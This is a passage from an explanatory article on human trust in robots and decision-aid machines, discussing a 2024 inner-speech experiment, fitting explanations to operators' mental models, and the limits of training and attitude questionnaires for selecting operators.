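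Conflict between person and robot could explain why the robot's inner speech helped in one setting and hurt in the other. A nurse learning a procedure wants to know why each instrument goes where it does, and the inner speech helps her do her job. The participant in the threat simulation already had an opinion, and the inner speech mostly gave reasons why that opinion was wrong. Matthews and colleagues also mention physical presence, since some of the positive studies used a robot in the room and the threat simulation didn't.

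These differences occur together, so we can't tell from the studies which one matters. An experiment could use the same robot and task, and vary only whether the robot agrees with its partner and whether it thinks aloud. If inner speech helped when they agreed and hurt when they disagreed, conflict would be the likely reason for the different results. Antonio Chella and Arianna Pipitone, who did much of the research in which inner speech helped, also co-authored the 2024 experiment. They had good reason to hope it would help again, which makes the negative result more believable.

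### Fitting explanations, training and selection to people

The conference paper *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise* suggests that the theory can guide the design of systems that reduce conflict. According to the longer review, however, the theory can't yet support explicit recommendations, such as how humanlike a robot should be for a given task and user. The review's general suggestions are still worth considering, along with some related ideas about training and selecting operators.

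One suggestion is to fit the machine's explanations to the operator's mental model of it. An officer who sees the machine as a tool would get readings, weights and error rates. One who sees it as a teammate would also be told how it understands her aims and why it reached a different conclusion. This requires first finding out which model she has. Matthews and colleagues note that people are only partly aware of their mental models, that questionnaires don't distinguish the models well, and that the model may change during use.

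The 2024 experiment doesn't test this suggestion, because it compared ways of talking, not how well each one matched the listener. Its result is still evidence against giving everyone a chatty robot. Until researchers know more, a short technical explanation seems the safer default, because both mental models require performance trust. The officer could ask for more if she wanted.

Another risk of matching, even with better measurement, is that an explanation that suits the officer may persuade her without giving her better evidence. Manufacturers would have a commercial incentive to sell a machine that could do this. Explanations should be judged by whether she follows the machine more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

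Training for people who trust machines too readily could stress how often the machine fails. Specific figures, such as that only 28% of a detector's alarms are real in a certain setting, would probably work better than a general warning that "no system is perfect". An officer who learns the figure knows how to treat an alarm, but the general warning may not change what the officer does. This training could backfire with people who think in all-or-none terms.

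For people who dislike robots, training could instead stress that the machine only computes. This follows from the theory, because a person who objects to humanlike robots might accept the same analysis from an instrument. But in the convoy experiment, people who disliked interacting with robots tended to trust even the robot with physical evidence less, although the link was weak. An officer who hears that a face-reading machine only does calculations may also reasonably ask how calculations can reveal what a man intends.

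The questionnaires also predict trust too weakly for employers to use them to select operators with moderate attitudes. Such selection would assume that enthusiasts will trust machines too much and people who dislike robots will trust them too little. Even the RoTA score that best predicted trust in the convoy robot explains only about 20% of the differences in trust between people, so employers would reject many candidates who would behave normally and accept many who wouldn't.

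A moderate attitude can also be poorly calibrated. An officer with middling trust in every machine would trust an excellent trace detector too little and a worthless lie detector too much. None of these experiments trained or selected operators and then measured whether their decisions improved. An employer who needs to choose now could test candidates on practice cases with known answers, including some in which the machine is wrong, and hire the people who can tell when to overrule it.
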